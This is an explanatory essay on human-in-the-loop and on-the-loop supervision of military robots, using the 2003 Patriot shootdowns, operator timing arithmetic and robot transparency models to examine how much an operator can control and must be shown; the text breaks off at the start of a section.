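# Operators in and on the loop of military robots: what they must be shown and what must be recorded

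## What do "in the loop" and "on the loop" mean for a military robot?

A military robot with a human in the loop waits for a person to approve an action before carrying it out. A robot with a human on the loop acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In either case, designers have reason to show the person as much as possible of what the robot does, and to store it, because the person is usually a trained professional and a mistake can kill. But someone who has to look at everything may be unable to use the robot at all. How far designers can show the person enough and still keep the robot usable depends a good deal on which arrangement they have chosen.

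### The robot and its loop

Experts disagree about what a robot is. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, describes robots as essentially machines that can sense and act according to their programming. A military robot is such a machine used by an armed force, with or without a weapon. It does not have to move. The SGR-1, a sentry gun that South Korea installed for testing along the Demilitarized Zone in 2010, stays in one place and detects people with heat and motion sensors.

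The loop is the cycle from a sensor reading to an action and back to the sensors. The robot senses, its software interprets the readings ("a person, walking, 300 metres away"), someone or something decides what to do, the robot acts, and someone or something checks the result. Air forces shorten most of this to "observe, orient, decide, act", as Air & Space Forces Magazine explained in an item on unmanned aircraft. Engineers have a similar list, which *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens) gives as acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. Neither list has a separate step for checking the result, but checking deserves one when the robot is armed. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell) includes such a step in its simulation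 of armed unmanned aircraft, where firing is followed by battle damage assessment to establish whether the weapon hit and had the desired effect.

### What happens if the operator does nothing?

Whether a human is in, on or out of this loop depends on what happens if the operator does nothing. The human is in the loop if the action does not happen, on the loop if it goes ahead but the operator could have stopped it, and out of the loop if it goes ahead and nobody could have intervened in time.

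In this test, an operator who does "nothing" may have chosen not to act, but may also be asleep, busy with another alarm, or pressing a button when the radio link is dead. The test also shows when a description of a weapon is incomplete. Germany designed the NBS Mantis, a gun system, to shoot down projectiles aimed at its bases in Afghanistan, with an engagement process that the operator "only has to monitor". Human Rights Watch could not establish from its sources whether the operator could also override it. Without that power, the operator was out of the loop rather than on it, however closely he watched.

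The three terms entered the public argument about weapons largely through that 2012 report, which defined them together. Human Rights Watch did not claim to have coined them. It wrote that people "often divided" robotic weapons in this way, and it quoted a forecast from the United States Air Force's (2009) long-range plan for unmanned aircraft that humans would increasingly be on the loop rather than in it. The terms are still in use: DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites the 2012 report for the meaning of "in the loop" and notes that the phrase appears in White House nuclear policy, which forbids agencies to use AI intended to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

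"In the loop" also has an unrelated meaning, which causes some confusion. *Managing Multiple Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles* (Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre, 2004) uses the phrase to refer to the operator's awareness and workload. An operator who has lost track of events is out of the loop in this sense, even if the robot still waits for his approval.

### Consent, exception and the American categories

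Engineers had names for the first two positions before they were discussed in the debate about weapons. Management by consent means the machine proposes an action and carries it out only if the person agrees. Management by exception means the machine acts unless the person objects. Both appear on a ten-level scale of automation that the engineer Thomas Sheridan developed in the 1970s. At level 5, the machine carries out its suggestion if the supervisor approves. At level 6, it gives the supervisor a limited time to veto the action before carrying it out automatically. From level 7 up, it acts first, and the levels differ only in whether it informs anyone afterwards.

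| If the operator does nothing | Position | Engineering term | Level on Sheridan's scale | Nearest US category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action does not happen | Human in the loop | Management by consent | 5 | Semi-autonomous weapon system |
| The action goes ahead, and the operator could have stopped it | Human on the loop | Management by exception | 6 | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system |
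| The action goes ahead, and nobody could have stopped it in time | Human out of the loop | – | 7 to 10 | Autonomous weapon system without operator supervision |

Management by exception is much older than robots. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, a study of air traffic control, trace it to writers on factory management, among them Frederick Taylor, who advised in 1911 that a manager should receive only condensed reports in which an assistant had already pointed out the unusually good and unusually bad results. Taylor's advice concerns what a supervisor sees, whereas Level 6 is a rule about what happens by default. The two are usually combined, but they do not have to be. A console for a human on the loop could display every sensor reading, and a console for a human in the loop could display one line of text and two buttons.

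Dekker and Woods also distinguish anomalies from exceptions. An anomaly is a departure from what one expects in the process itself, such as a stranger walking towards a guarded fence at night. An exception, in their usage, is a judgement that whoever is handling the process is handling it badly or soon will be. For example, an operator might judge that a robot is about to treat a shepherd as an attacker. This is much harder than spotting the anomaly, because the operator has to assess the robot as well as the stranger.

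The American categories fit the loop terms only roughly. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matched them term by term, and the match for "on the loop" is fairly close. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) currently defines an operator-supervised weapon (called "human-supervised" in the 2012 edition) as one designed so that operators can intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable levels of damage occur. The Department still classes these weapons as autonomous, even though a human is on the loop.

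The term "semi-autonomous" fits poorly with the distinction between in the loop and on the loop. The Department defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks. Because the definition depends on who selected the target, it includes "fire and forget" homing missiles and allows software to choose when to fire. If an operator marks a figure on the screen as a target and leaves the timing to the machine, the weapon is semi-autonomous, yet it will fire even if he does nothing further. By the do-nothing test, he was in the loop for the selection and, at best, on the loop for the shot.

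None of this usage is settled. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* describes the Department's definition of an autonomous weapon as the one most often cited from any state, and as a starting point for other bodies, including the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. But *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) starts from the observation that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

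### One robot, several positions

A hypothetical armed ground robot guards the perimeter of a base. It drives along the inside of a fence and carries a thermal camera, a loudspeaker and a machine gun. An operator supervises it from a control room. Real systems have similar features. Israel has used an unmanned vehicle, the Guardium, for programmed patrols along its border with Gaza. The South Korean SGR-1 alerts soldiers in a command centre, who can talk to the person it has found and decide whether to fire.

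Whether a human is in, on or out of the loop depends on which of this robot's functions is meant. The human is out of the loop for braking, because the robot brakes for a ditch before anyone could react, and nobody objects to this. The operator is on the loop for patrol routes, which the robot picks itself but the operator can see on a map and cancel. For firing, the operator is in the loop, because the robot may fire only after the operator approves.

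Cummings and Mitchell make the same point about unmanned aircraft, whose control they divide into nested loops. Keeping the aircraft in the air is the innermost loop, followed by navigation and then management of the mission and the weapons. They criticise earlier experiments for assigning one level of automation to all the loops. In the most automated version of their own simulation, four aircraft armed and fired automatically unless the operator vetoed the action, while the operator still changed their routes by hand. That is the reverse of the perimeter robot, and it shows that the weapon need not be the function under the tightest control. Changing a setting can also quickly change the operator's position. According to Human Rights Watch, the SGR-1 could not fire without a human command as the South Koreans were then using it, but an engineering journal had reported that it also had an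 automatic mode.

The Department of Defense defines a remotely operated platform as one that is "actively" controlled by an operator who is not physically on it. The do-nothing test does not distinguish remote control from a human in the loop, since in both cases the gun does not fire if the operator does nothing, and Human Rights Watch classes the armed drones of 2012 as having a human in the loop. But under remote control the operator finds the target and aims, so he knows why the gun points where it does. With a human in the loop, the software finds the target and aims, and the operator has to judge a proposal whose grounds he may not know. Supervision can also be remote. Northrop Grumman described the mission operator of its X-47B aircraft as someone who starts a preprogrammed flight with mouse clicks and then monitors it without actively flying it.

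### One approach in both modes

At ten past two in the morning, the robot's thermal camera detects a warm shape 300 metres outside the fence. The software classifies it as a person walking towards the base and finds no friendly patrol in the area. The person is carrying something long, which the software gives a 70 per cent probability of being a rifle. The robot plays a recorded warning, for which the operator is only on the loop. The person keeps walking. At 100 metres, the next step in the robot's programmed rules is to fire.

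Up to this point the two modes are identical. Suppose first that the human is in the loop for firing. A tone sounds in the control room, and the console shows the camera picture with a request for approval while the gun stays locked. The operator can approve, refuse, or take more time to zoom in, speak through the loudspeaker or ring the guard commander. But she is on the telephone about an alarm at another gate and does not see the request. The robot keeps tracking the figure without firing, so he lives if he is a shepherd with a staff, but reaches the fence if he is an attacker.

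When the human is on the loop, the console displays the same picture with a stop button and a twenty-second countdown. The operator is on the same telephone call and does not look up. At zero the robot fires, whether the person is the shepherd or the attacker, and then turns its camera on the body to check for movement. If she had looked up, she would have had slightly less than twenty seconds to stop it, because a stop command takes time to travel and to take effect. The time to intervene is the interval between the announcement of an action and the last moment at which a person can stop it. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, the box that offered a veto appeared up to 30 seconds before the aircraft armed or fired.

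A lapse of attention therefore leaves a threat unanswered when the human is in the loop, but lets the robot fire an unwanted shot when the human is on the loop. This helps to explain why the United States first allowed supervised weapons for defence against incoming missiles and similar threats, where a late response is useless and the target is an object. A version of the perimeter robot that fired on people unless somebody stopped it would need approval from senior officials under the American rules.

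### The operator, and what she can find out

The woman on the telephone is a professional operator, a person whom an armed force has trained and assigned to control or supervise the robot. The owner of a robotic lawnmower is a lay user, who may never have opened the manual and has no duty to watch the machine. Designers can expect more of the operator because she knows the symbols on the screen and has practised the stop procedure, but they cannot expect her to know how the classifier works. The developer knows how it works and can spend a week on a single log file, but is not in the control room at ten past two.

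The operator's commander decides where the robot patrols, in which mode, and what counts as a threat. These choices are part of the wider loop that The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* describes, in which people define the targets in advance. Naval mines are its plainest example. Programmers define the acoustic signature to which a mine responds, and after that no operator has any part in the explosion. An investigator arrives last, perhaps months later. He has time and knows the outcome, but he depends entirely on what someone thought to store.

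All these people might want behaviour data: the robot's sensor inputs, internal states, decisions, commands, actions and faults, with the time of each. The display is the part the operator sees during the mission, and the recording is the part the system stores for later use, whether or not anyone looks at it at the time. The two can differ widely. Cummings and Mitchell gave their operators a map, messages and a mission schedule, while software stored every mouse click, each aircraft's position every ten seconds, and the time of every change in an aircraft's status.

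Transparency is the degree to which a person can find out what the robot is doing, why, how reliably, and what it will do next. It depends on who the person is and when they need the information. If the perimeter robot stores its 70 per cent estimate but displays only the word "armed", an investigator can later find out how doubtful the identification was, but the operator cannot see that doubt during the twenty seconds in which it might change her mind.

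## How much control does an operator have in each position?

An operator on the loop controls a shot only if she can stop it before the robot fires, so her control depends partly on whether she has enough time. An operator in the loop has no such deadline, but she can still approve a shot without really examining it.

### Counting the seconds

Suppose the perimeter robot gives 12 seconds' warning before it fires instead of 20, and the operator is on the loop and at her console. The timings are illustrative. The warning takes 1 second to cross the radio link. She needs 3 seconds to notice it, 4 to understand what the picture shows and 2 to decide, and her stop command takes 1 second to travel back. The total is 11 seconds, which leaves 1 to spare. If she needs 6 seconds to understand the picture because a wall half hides the figure, the total rises to 13 and the robot fires before her command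 arrives.

Suppose she supervises two such robots at opposite ends of the base, and both announce at the same moment that they are about to fire. She deals with them one at a time.

| Step | First alert: finished at second | Second alert: finished at second |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement reaches the console | 1 | 1 |
| Operator notices it | 4 | 13 |
| Operator understands it | 8 | 17 |
| Operator decides | 10 | 19 |
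| Stop command reaches the robot | 11 | 20 |

With the operator on the loop, the second robot fires at second 12, before she has properly noticed its alert. With her in the loop, it holds its fire until she answers at second 20. In those eight extra seconds, a person walking towards the fence covers about eleven metres, and a missile flying at the speed of sound covers 2.7 kilometres.

With these timings, *n* simultaneous alerts take 9*n* + 2 seconds. A twelve-second warning therefore allows for one alert. Cummings and Mitchell gave their operators at most thirty seconds to veto a shot, which would allow for three.

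Some real weapons act too quickly for an operator to intervene even once. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, gives a reported time of around six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode for several short-range systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1. An operator sitting beside such a system has no radio delay, but she would still need nine seconds to notice, understand and decide. Her main decision comes earlier, when she chooses whether to switch on the automatic mode and within what limits.

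### How each position fails

The typical failure in the loop is routine approval. Suppose the robot has requested permission to fire two hundred times during an exercise, and every request has been correct. Studying the picture takes the operator four seconds and has never changed her answer, so she stops studying it. She still presses the button, and the log still records that a person approved the shot, but in effect the robot's classifier alone determines whether it fires. *Management by Consent in Human-Machine Systems*, a 2001 study of airline pilots by Olson and Sarter, describes a related failure, in which pilots accepted what the flight automation proposed without noticing that it conflicted with their own intentions.

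On the loop, the operator has nothing to approve and may have nothing to do for hours. She loses track of what is going on, notices the problem late and then needs time to understand it. In the example above, if noticing takes six seconds instead of three and understanding takes eight instead of four, her stop command arrives at second 18. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes this problem, drawing on Hawley's more than 35 years of work on air defence as an engineering psychologist, most recently at the US Army Research Laboratory. An Army general described it to the laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley writes that operators who have handed a task to automation are slower to detect an abnormal situation and take suitable action, and that over the years they may lose the skill to do the task themselves.

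In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified the underlying difficulty. Designers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than a person, then ask an operator to check the machine's work. They also leave the operator whatever they could not automate, which tends to be the hardest part, while taking away the daily practice that would have prepared the operator for it.

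Endsley and Kiris tested part of this in 1995 with a navigation task in which an expert system gave advice or took over the decisions. When the system failed, people with poorer awareness of the situation took longer to decide. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they had gone from actively working on the problem to passively watching. How much awareness they lost depended on how much control they had kept. This favours keeping the human in the loop, provided that giving approval is real work, because an operator who presses "approve" by habit is as passive as one who watches.

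Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared the two positions in 2002. Twelve people looked for targets with one, two or four simulated unmanned aircraft, under manual control, management by consent or management by exception. The decision aid was always right for half of them and right 95 per cent of the time for the others, which they were not told in advance. People performed clearly better under management by consent than under either of the others. The effect of the automation level on ratings of workload, awareness and trust depended on the number of aircraft and the reliability of the aid. The sample was small, and four aircraft do not amount to a mass attack. Hawley argues the opposite for large ballistic missile attacks, because operators who must approve each shot could be overwhelmed when many missiles arrive together.

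### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot air and missile defence system has been used in war with operators in both positions. The human is in the loop in its semi-automatic mode and on the loop in its automatic mode. Operators can also abort a missile after launch.

The logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where targets are more ambiguous and friendly aircraft are also flying. Hawley adds that the automatic mode gives operators few points at which to influence an engagement once it is under way. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it advised against using this mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 because ballistic missiles left too little time for any other mode, and the Army came out of the war with great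 confidence in it.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base and killed both men aboard. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a symbol on the battery crew's radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. They interrogated the track for a friendly identification signal and got no reply, most likely because the aircraft's transponder had lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had little idea of what else was in the sky.

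The Ministry says the crew had about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The figures may cover different intervals, but the difference matters because a minute is long enough to question a track, while ten seconds is barely enough to read one.

It is also unclear which position the crew were in. In the British account, the crew launched the missile, which would put them in the loop. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, described Patriot's operating protocol in that war as "largely automatic". Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) also mark the shootdowns as "believed" to have happened in automatic mode. So the crew either approved a wrong proposal or failed to stop a wrong action. Training taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the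 system, which would have encouraged either mistake.

The British board of inquiry thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew that delays firing at a real anti-radiation missile may lose the radar and their lives. American investigators concluded that the crew had fired within the rules and blamed the transponder for the misidentification; *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports the firing as "perceived self-defense". The British board also blamed Patriot's classification criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. An aircraft descending to land could meet these criteria.

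After this, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. By the do-nothing test, this put a human back in the loop. Then a Patriot radar showed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the crews to prepare. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or did not remember, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 with its own seeker, and killed the pilot.

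The tactical director was in the loop and gave an order, but he misjudged what it would do. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considered this criticism hindsight and doubted that the crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

These two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of the eleven engagements by American Patriot units in the war. The other nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board judged the missile defence as a whole a substantial success. It also pointed out that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, compared with nine enemy missiles, and that with about sixty Patriot units deployed, there were millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. As an illustration, one error per million observations would produce three false alarms in three million, and a crew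 taught to trust the system would have no way to tell them from the nine real missiles.

Besides the operators' position, the Board blamed the failure of the identification system, which had performed badly in many exercises, and the poor exchange of information between Patriot and other air defences. An Army briefing, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), faulted training. Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied.

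The Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and they fired no more missiles in that war. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still held that authority. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement, with new software, displays and training to support it. The Army added oversight to the decision chain and taught trainees to question the system's classifications, but it did not substantially lengthen the training. In a 2006 test of new software meant to fix many of the 2003 faults, Hawley's team found that shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent. He reported in 2017 that such incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. In his view, an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is in.

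### How many robots can one person supervise?

A Patriot crew supervises one system, but armed forces would like one person to supervise many robots. At a workshop recorded in the National Research Council's *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005), the computer scientist Michael Goodrich framed this as a problem of neglect, asking how long an operator can ignore one robot in favour of another before performance falls below an acceptable level. That time depends on how complex the task is and how much the robot can do alone.

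Charles Shoemaker of the Army Research Laboratory, another speaker at the workshop, reported that experimental ground vehicles drove themselves about 88 per cent of the time over 600 kilometres of runs, and that human interventions lasted one to three minutes. If each vehicle needs a person 12 per cent of the time, one operator could in theory look after eight, but only if the vehicles took turns. If they get into difficulty independently, an operator would find two or more needing her at once roughly 7 per cent of the time with four vehicles and 25 per cent with eight. A vehicle stuck in a ditch can wait briefly, but armed robots that act unless stopped raise the two-alert problem again, because one may act while the operator is dealing with another. Attackers may well arrange for the alerts to coincide.

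A single commander supervised more than a hundred robots in OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that tested swarms of small air and ground robots in mock towns until 2021. Julie Adams and colleagues estimated the workload of one team's swarm commanders from body-worn sensors. It often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commanders completed their missions. They managed this by giving the swarm tasks, such as surveying a building, and leaving individual robots to the software. The trials show that one person can direct a hundred robots, but not that she could judge a hundred proposed shots. By the arithmetic above, even three at once would take her 29 seconds.

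The operator must also judge when to step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 staff and doctoral students from two Australian research institutions supervised a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels, each with a planned failure. The robot's movements were recorded in advance, so everyone saw the same behaviour until they intervened. They could intervene once per tunnel, by setting a point for the robot to drive to. The eleven novices stepped in significantly earlier than the eleven intermediate and five experienced participants, who waited until closer to the failure point. One experienced participant said he had first given the robot enough time to explore by itself.

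The experimenters then continued the simulation from that point to measure the effect of each intervention. With help from experienced or intermediate participants, the robot explored more of the tunnels than it did alone. Help from novices made no significant difference. In one tunnel, the robot did better without any help. Novices were still about as confident as experienced participants, rating their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 compared with 6.8, while intermediate participants rated theirs at 4.2.

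Five experienced people are a small group, and the statistics may make the differences look firmer than they are. The reported degrees of freedom fit an analysis that treated the 108 runs as independent, although each person contributed four. A more important limit for weapons is that leaving a robot alone too long in the tunnels lost only a few minutes. With a twelve-second countdown, even two seconds is too long for an operator to wait to see whether the robot will correct itself. An operator in the loop can be as patient as the experts without risking an unwanted shot, because the robot doesn't fire until she approves.

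### When the link fails

All these timings assume a working radio link. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch et al., 2023) lists three reasons why armed forces want autonomous systems: speed, the large number of robots, and poor connections, including deliberate jamming.

Jamming can take away control just by delaying the link. If the delay grows from one second to two in each direction, the operator's 11 seconds become 13, and her stop command arrives after the shot. If jamming cuts the link, a human on the loop is immediately out of the loop, although nobody has changed a setting. The console may keep showing the last picture it received.

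An operator in the loop remains there when the link fails, but the robot cannot then be used as a weapon. An enemy with a jammer can cause this at any time, so designers are tempted to let the robot do more by itself. When the link is too weak for video but can still carry a short command, they might let the robot act unless the operator stops it. This moves her from in the loop to on the loop, and she has to decide whether to veto shots she cannot see. When contact is lost completely, they might let the robot continue on its earlier orders, which moves her out of the loop.

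In Ukraine, pilots of small attack drones often lose the video feed shortly before reaching the target, because of jamming or because the drone has dropped below the radio horizon. A fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone keeps the pilot in control, since radio jamming does not affect it. Alternatively, software can lock on to a target the pilot has marked and complete the attack without the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Armies are unlikely to give up gains of that size just to keep the pilot in control to the end. With such software, the pilot remains in the loop for choosing what to attack, but cannot stop the attack if a civilian approaches the target after the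 link is lost.

### Do the labels promise too much?

Critics complain that the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" do not specify how much control an operator has, although they sound as if they do. Hawley writes that American air defences have had to operate under "positive human control" for about twenty years, but that nobody has clearly defined this requirement. In his experience, developers and commanders declare it met if there is "a warm body" at the console. *Meaning-less Human Control* argues that successive upgrades have left operators of air defence weapons with ever smaller but inherently complex tasks, and that the wide use of these weapons has helped to make this diminished role look acceptable.

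The labels can also lead to misplaced blame. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn of what others have called a moral crumple zone, in which a person without the time or information to intervene is blamed for a faulty design. The reprimand proposed for the Patriot tactical director looks like an example.

The best-known alternative is "meaningful human control". In the version that van Diggelen and colleagues defend, people must make all the moral decisions, with enough time and awareness to make them, but they need not make them at the last moment. They can decide before a problem arises (prior control) or as it arises (real-time control). The perimeter robot's commander has hours to think when setting the rules for when it may fire, but doesn't know that a shepherd will turn up that night. The operator can see the shepherd but has only seconds to think. Van Diggelen and colleagues would settle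 as much as possible in advance and leave the operator to make last-minute corrections, which is sensible as long as the corrections are few and the link to the robot holds.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that even "control" is the wrong word, because it implies a robot with little autonomy and a human who micromanages it. The paper proposes modelling the relationship on mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve, within what limits and at what risk, and letting them work out how. This describes a swarm commander better than "on the loop" does, but it is less convincing for the decision to kill. Mission command relies on trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative in the subordinate, and the paper itself answers "Yes and No" to whether machines can meet several of mission command's principles.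 An order can also be meaningful as a command and still leave nobody able to stop a particular shot. International usage has been shifting too, and the paper reports that the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

The old labels are still useful because they describe what happens when the operator fails to act, which an engineer can test by leaving the console unattended. None of the newer terms can be checked so simply. This default also affects who dies, as the two-alert example shows. And the labels give reformers something definite to ask for. When the Defense Science Board wanted to change Patriot after 2003, it called for a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy and then specified the awareness, control and training that philosophy would require.

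Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, defends the human's place in the loop on different grounds. In 2009 he led an American Ranger platoon in a long firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position, so he authorised fire. The location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. He would have welcomed software that flagged contradictions in what he was hearing. He still opposes letting machines make such decisions in close ground combat, where a figure at a window may be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the open sea or at high altitude. His case shows that a capable person in the loop, with good information for the time, can approve the wrong shot. It also shows that person taking responsibility at once, which a robot cannot do.

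The critics are right that readers learn little about control from the label alone, but the remedy may be to add detail to it. The perimeter robot's commander would not know from "on the loop" that he must not give this operator a second robot on the same terms, but he would if the label were "on the loop, one alert at a time, with eleven seconds to press stop."

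## What does a professional operator need to be shown?

An operator who has time to stop a shot must still decide whether she should, using only what the console shows her. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2016) argued in *Why is my robot behaving like that?* that how much a robot should reveal depends on the user and on the robot's type and purpose.

### The case for showing a professional more

Theodorou and colleagues expect non-specialists to want an overview, and developers to want low-level data such as sensor readings. A group of robots needs a more condensed display than a single robot because it produces more information. They compare a military robot with a robotic receptionist to show why purpose matters. The receptionist's users are more likely to be non-technical and may prefer a simplified view. A military robot is much more likely to have a professional user "in or on the loop",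 and its work is dangerous, so they think its designers have more reason to "display and capture as much information about the agent's behaviour as possible".

That sentence mentions display and capture together, but the reasons for them differ. Danger is a reason for both. The operator's training is a reason only to display more, since a recorder stores the same data whoever is at the console. Her attention limits how much a display can usefully show, but not how much a recorder can store. Shortly before the passage on military robots, Theodorou and colleagues warn that exposing everything at all times to every type of user may overload people and make the system unusable.

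Their factors can also conflict. An armed robot's purpose is a reason to show the operator a lot of detail, but if the operator has eight of them, the type of system is a reason to show little about each. Theodorou and colleagues suggest that an overview of many robots could show them all as one entity, with averages. That would work for battery charge but not for weapons, because an average would hide the one robot in eight that is about to fire at a shepherd. Theodorou and colleagues do not rank the factors, but for an armed robot purpose should probably take priority, at least when that robot is about to act.

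Whatever the level of detail, they want users to be able to request an accurate, understandable account of the robot's capabilities, goals, progress, sensory inputs, reliability and any unexpected events. The perimeter robot's operator could ask how far away the camera can tell a person from a deer, what the robot is guarding, how much of the patrol it has finished, what the camera is picking up, how often the classifier is right in tonight's weather, and whether anything has broken down. The list omits the robot's next action, which she would want to know first because the robot has a machine gun.

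Theodorou and colleagues did not test this reasoning on soldiers, and they call the link between these factors and the right level of detail a hypothesis. A trained operator is neither a developer nor the kind of user covered by the main study they cite on what users can absorb. That study, by Tullio and colleagues, looked at people without a technical background, who could grasp basic ideas of machine learning but neither understood nor retained raw sensor information.

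Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, left the passage on military robots unchanged but revised some of the text around it. They had defined transparency as an "always-on" mechanism in 2016, but changed this to "always-available" in the journal version, which better suits a screen that gives details on request. They add that people overseeing robots that find and attack targets should have constant access to measurements of reliability in the current situation. They also concede that an understandable display must leave out detail, because a robot may make decisions faster than a person can tell one stimulus from the next. In a new section on security, they warn that the data that make a robot transparent may attract hackers, although the same data could help expose someone who had tampered with a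 weapon's vision system.

The journal version also describes ABOD3, software that displays a robot's plan as a diagram. Each element flashes when the robot uses it and then slowly dims, and users can hide branches they don't need. In experiments, untrained observers who saw this display alongside the robot understood much more accurately how it worked. They had no decisions to make, so the result is weak evidence that the display would help a soldier with seconds to stop a shot. Theodorou and colleagues end by calling for work to test "whether our beliefs are well-founded".

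### What, why and what next

The psychologist Jessie Chen and her colleagues published the US Army Research Laboratory's situation-awareness-based agent transparency model in 2014. It builds on Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is going on, understand it and anticipate what comes next. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani, Stowers and colleagues, 2018) describes three matching levels of information that a robot or software agent should give its operator. Level 1 covers its current state, goals and plans. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considers. Level 3 covers its forecasts, including likely consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty involved.

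For the perimeter robot, the levels might look like this when the figure comes within 100 metres of the fence:

| Level | What the operator learns | On the console |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the robot is doing and plans to do | Tracking one figure; recorded warning played; gun aimed; next step: fire |
| 2 | Why | Person approaching with a long object; no friendly patrol listed in the area; has crossed the 100-metre line after a warning |
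| 3 | What will probably happen, and how certain this is | Reaches the fence in about 70 seconds at his present pace; 70 per cent chance that the object is a rifle |

The model places uncertainty in level 3, so a designer who stopped at level 2 might leave out the doubt about the rifle, even though that doubt concerns what the man is carrying now. In Endsley's account each stage builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues treat their levels as independent, so a display could also give a forecast without the reasons for it.

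The forecast that the man will take seventy seconds to reach the fence is useful too, because the robot's rules may give the operator only twelve seconds to stop the shot. If the man is carrying a staff, there is no hurry to shoot, but if he has a rifle, he can fire from where he is and his walking pace hardly matters.

The laboratory built a display along these lines for a simulated robotic mule that carries an infantry squad's supplies. Its main icons, which a soldier should be able to read at a glance, show the robot's plan, the most important factor in its choice, such as time or resources, and the predicted outcome. The display also shows the software's estimate of what nearby soldiers are doing, and halos around some symbols mark uncertain information.

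Level 2 is the hardest to supply honestly. The robot can report the rule that leads it to fire, because a programmer wrote it. But it may be unable to report why its classifier identified a long object as a rifle, because a classifier trained on examples may not contain any reason a person could read. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), a report from the same laboratory, lists the transparency of machine learning as a subject for future research. The best evidence the console can show for the identification is probably the picture itself, with the supposed rifle outlined so that the operator can check it and disagree.

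By 2018, Chen and colleagues thought that a one-way flow of information might not be enough for complex military environments. In their two-way version, the human can question or correct the agent at each level, and the agent shows how it understands the division of work between them. For example, if the agent shows the three constraints its plan takes into account, an operator who knows from intelligence reports that one is irrelevant can tell the agent to drop it. The perimeter robot's operator could order it to hold its position (level 1), tell it that its list of friendly patrols is out of date (level 2), or tell it that the path bends away from the fence after thirty metres, so its forecast is wrong (level 3).

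Such corrections take longer than pressing a button. An operator in the loop can make them while the robot waits. An operator on the loop would mostly have to make them before anyone approached, or stop the shot first and explain afterwards. The operator may also be the one who is wrong about the patrol.

### Grounds for approval, warning for a veto

Operators in both positions can use all three levels, but what they need first depends on what happens if they do nothing.

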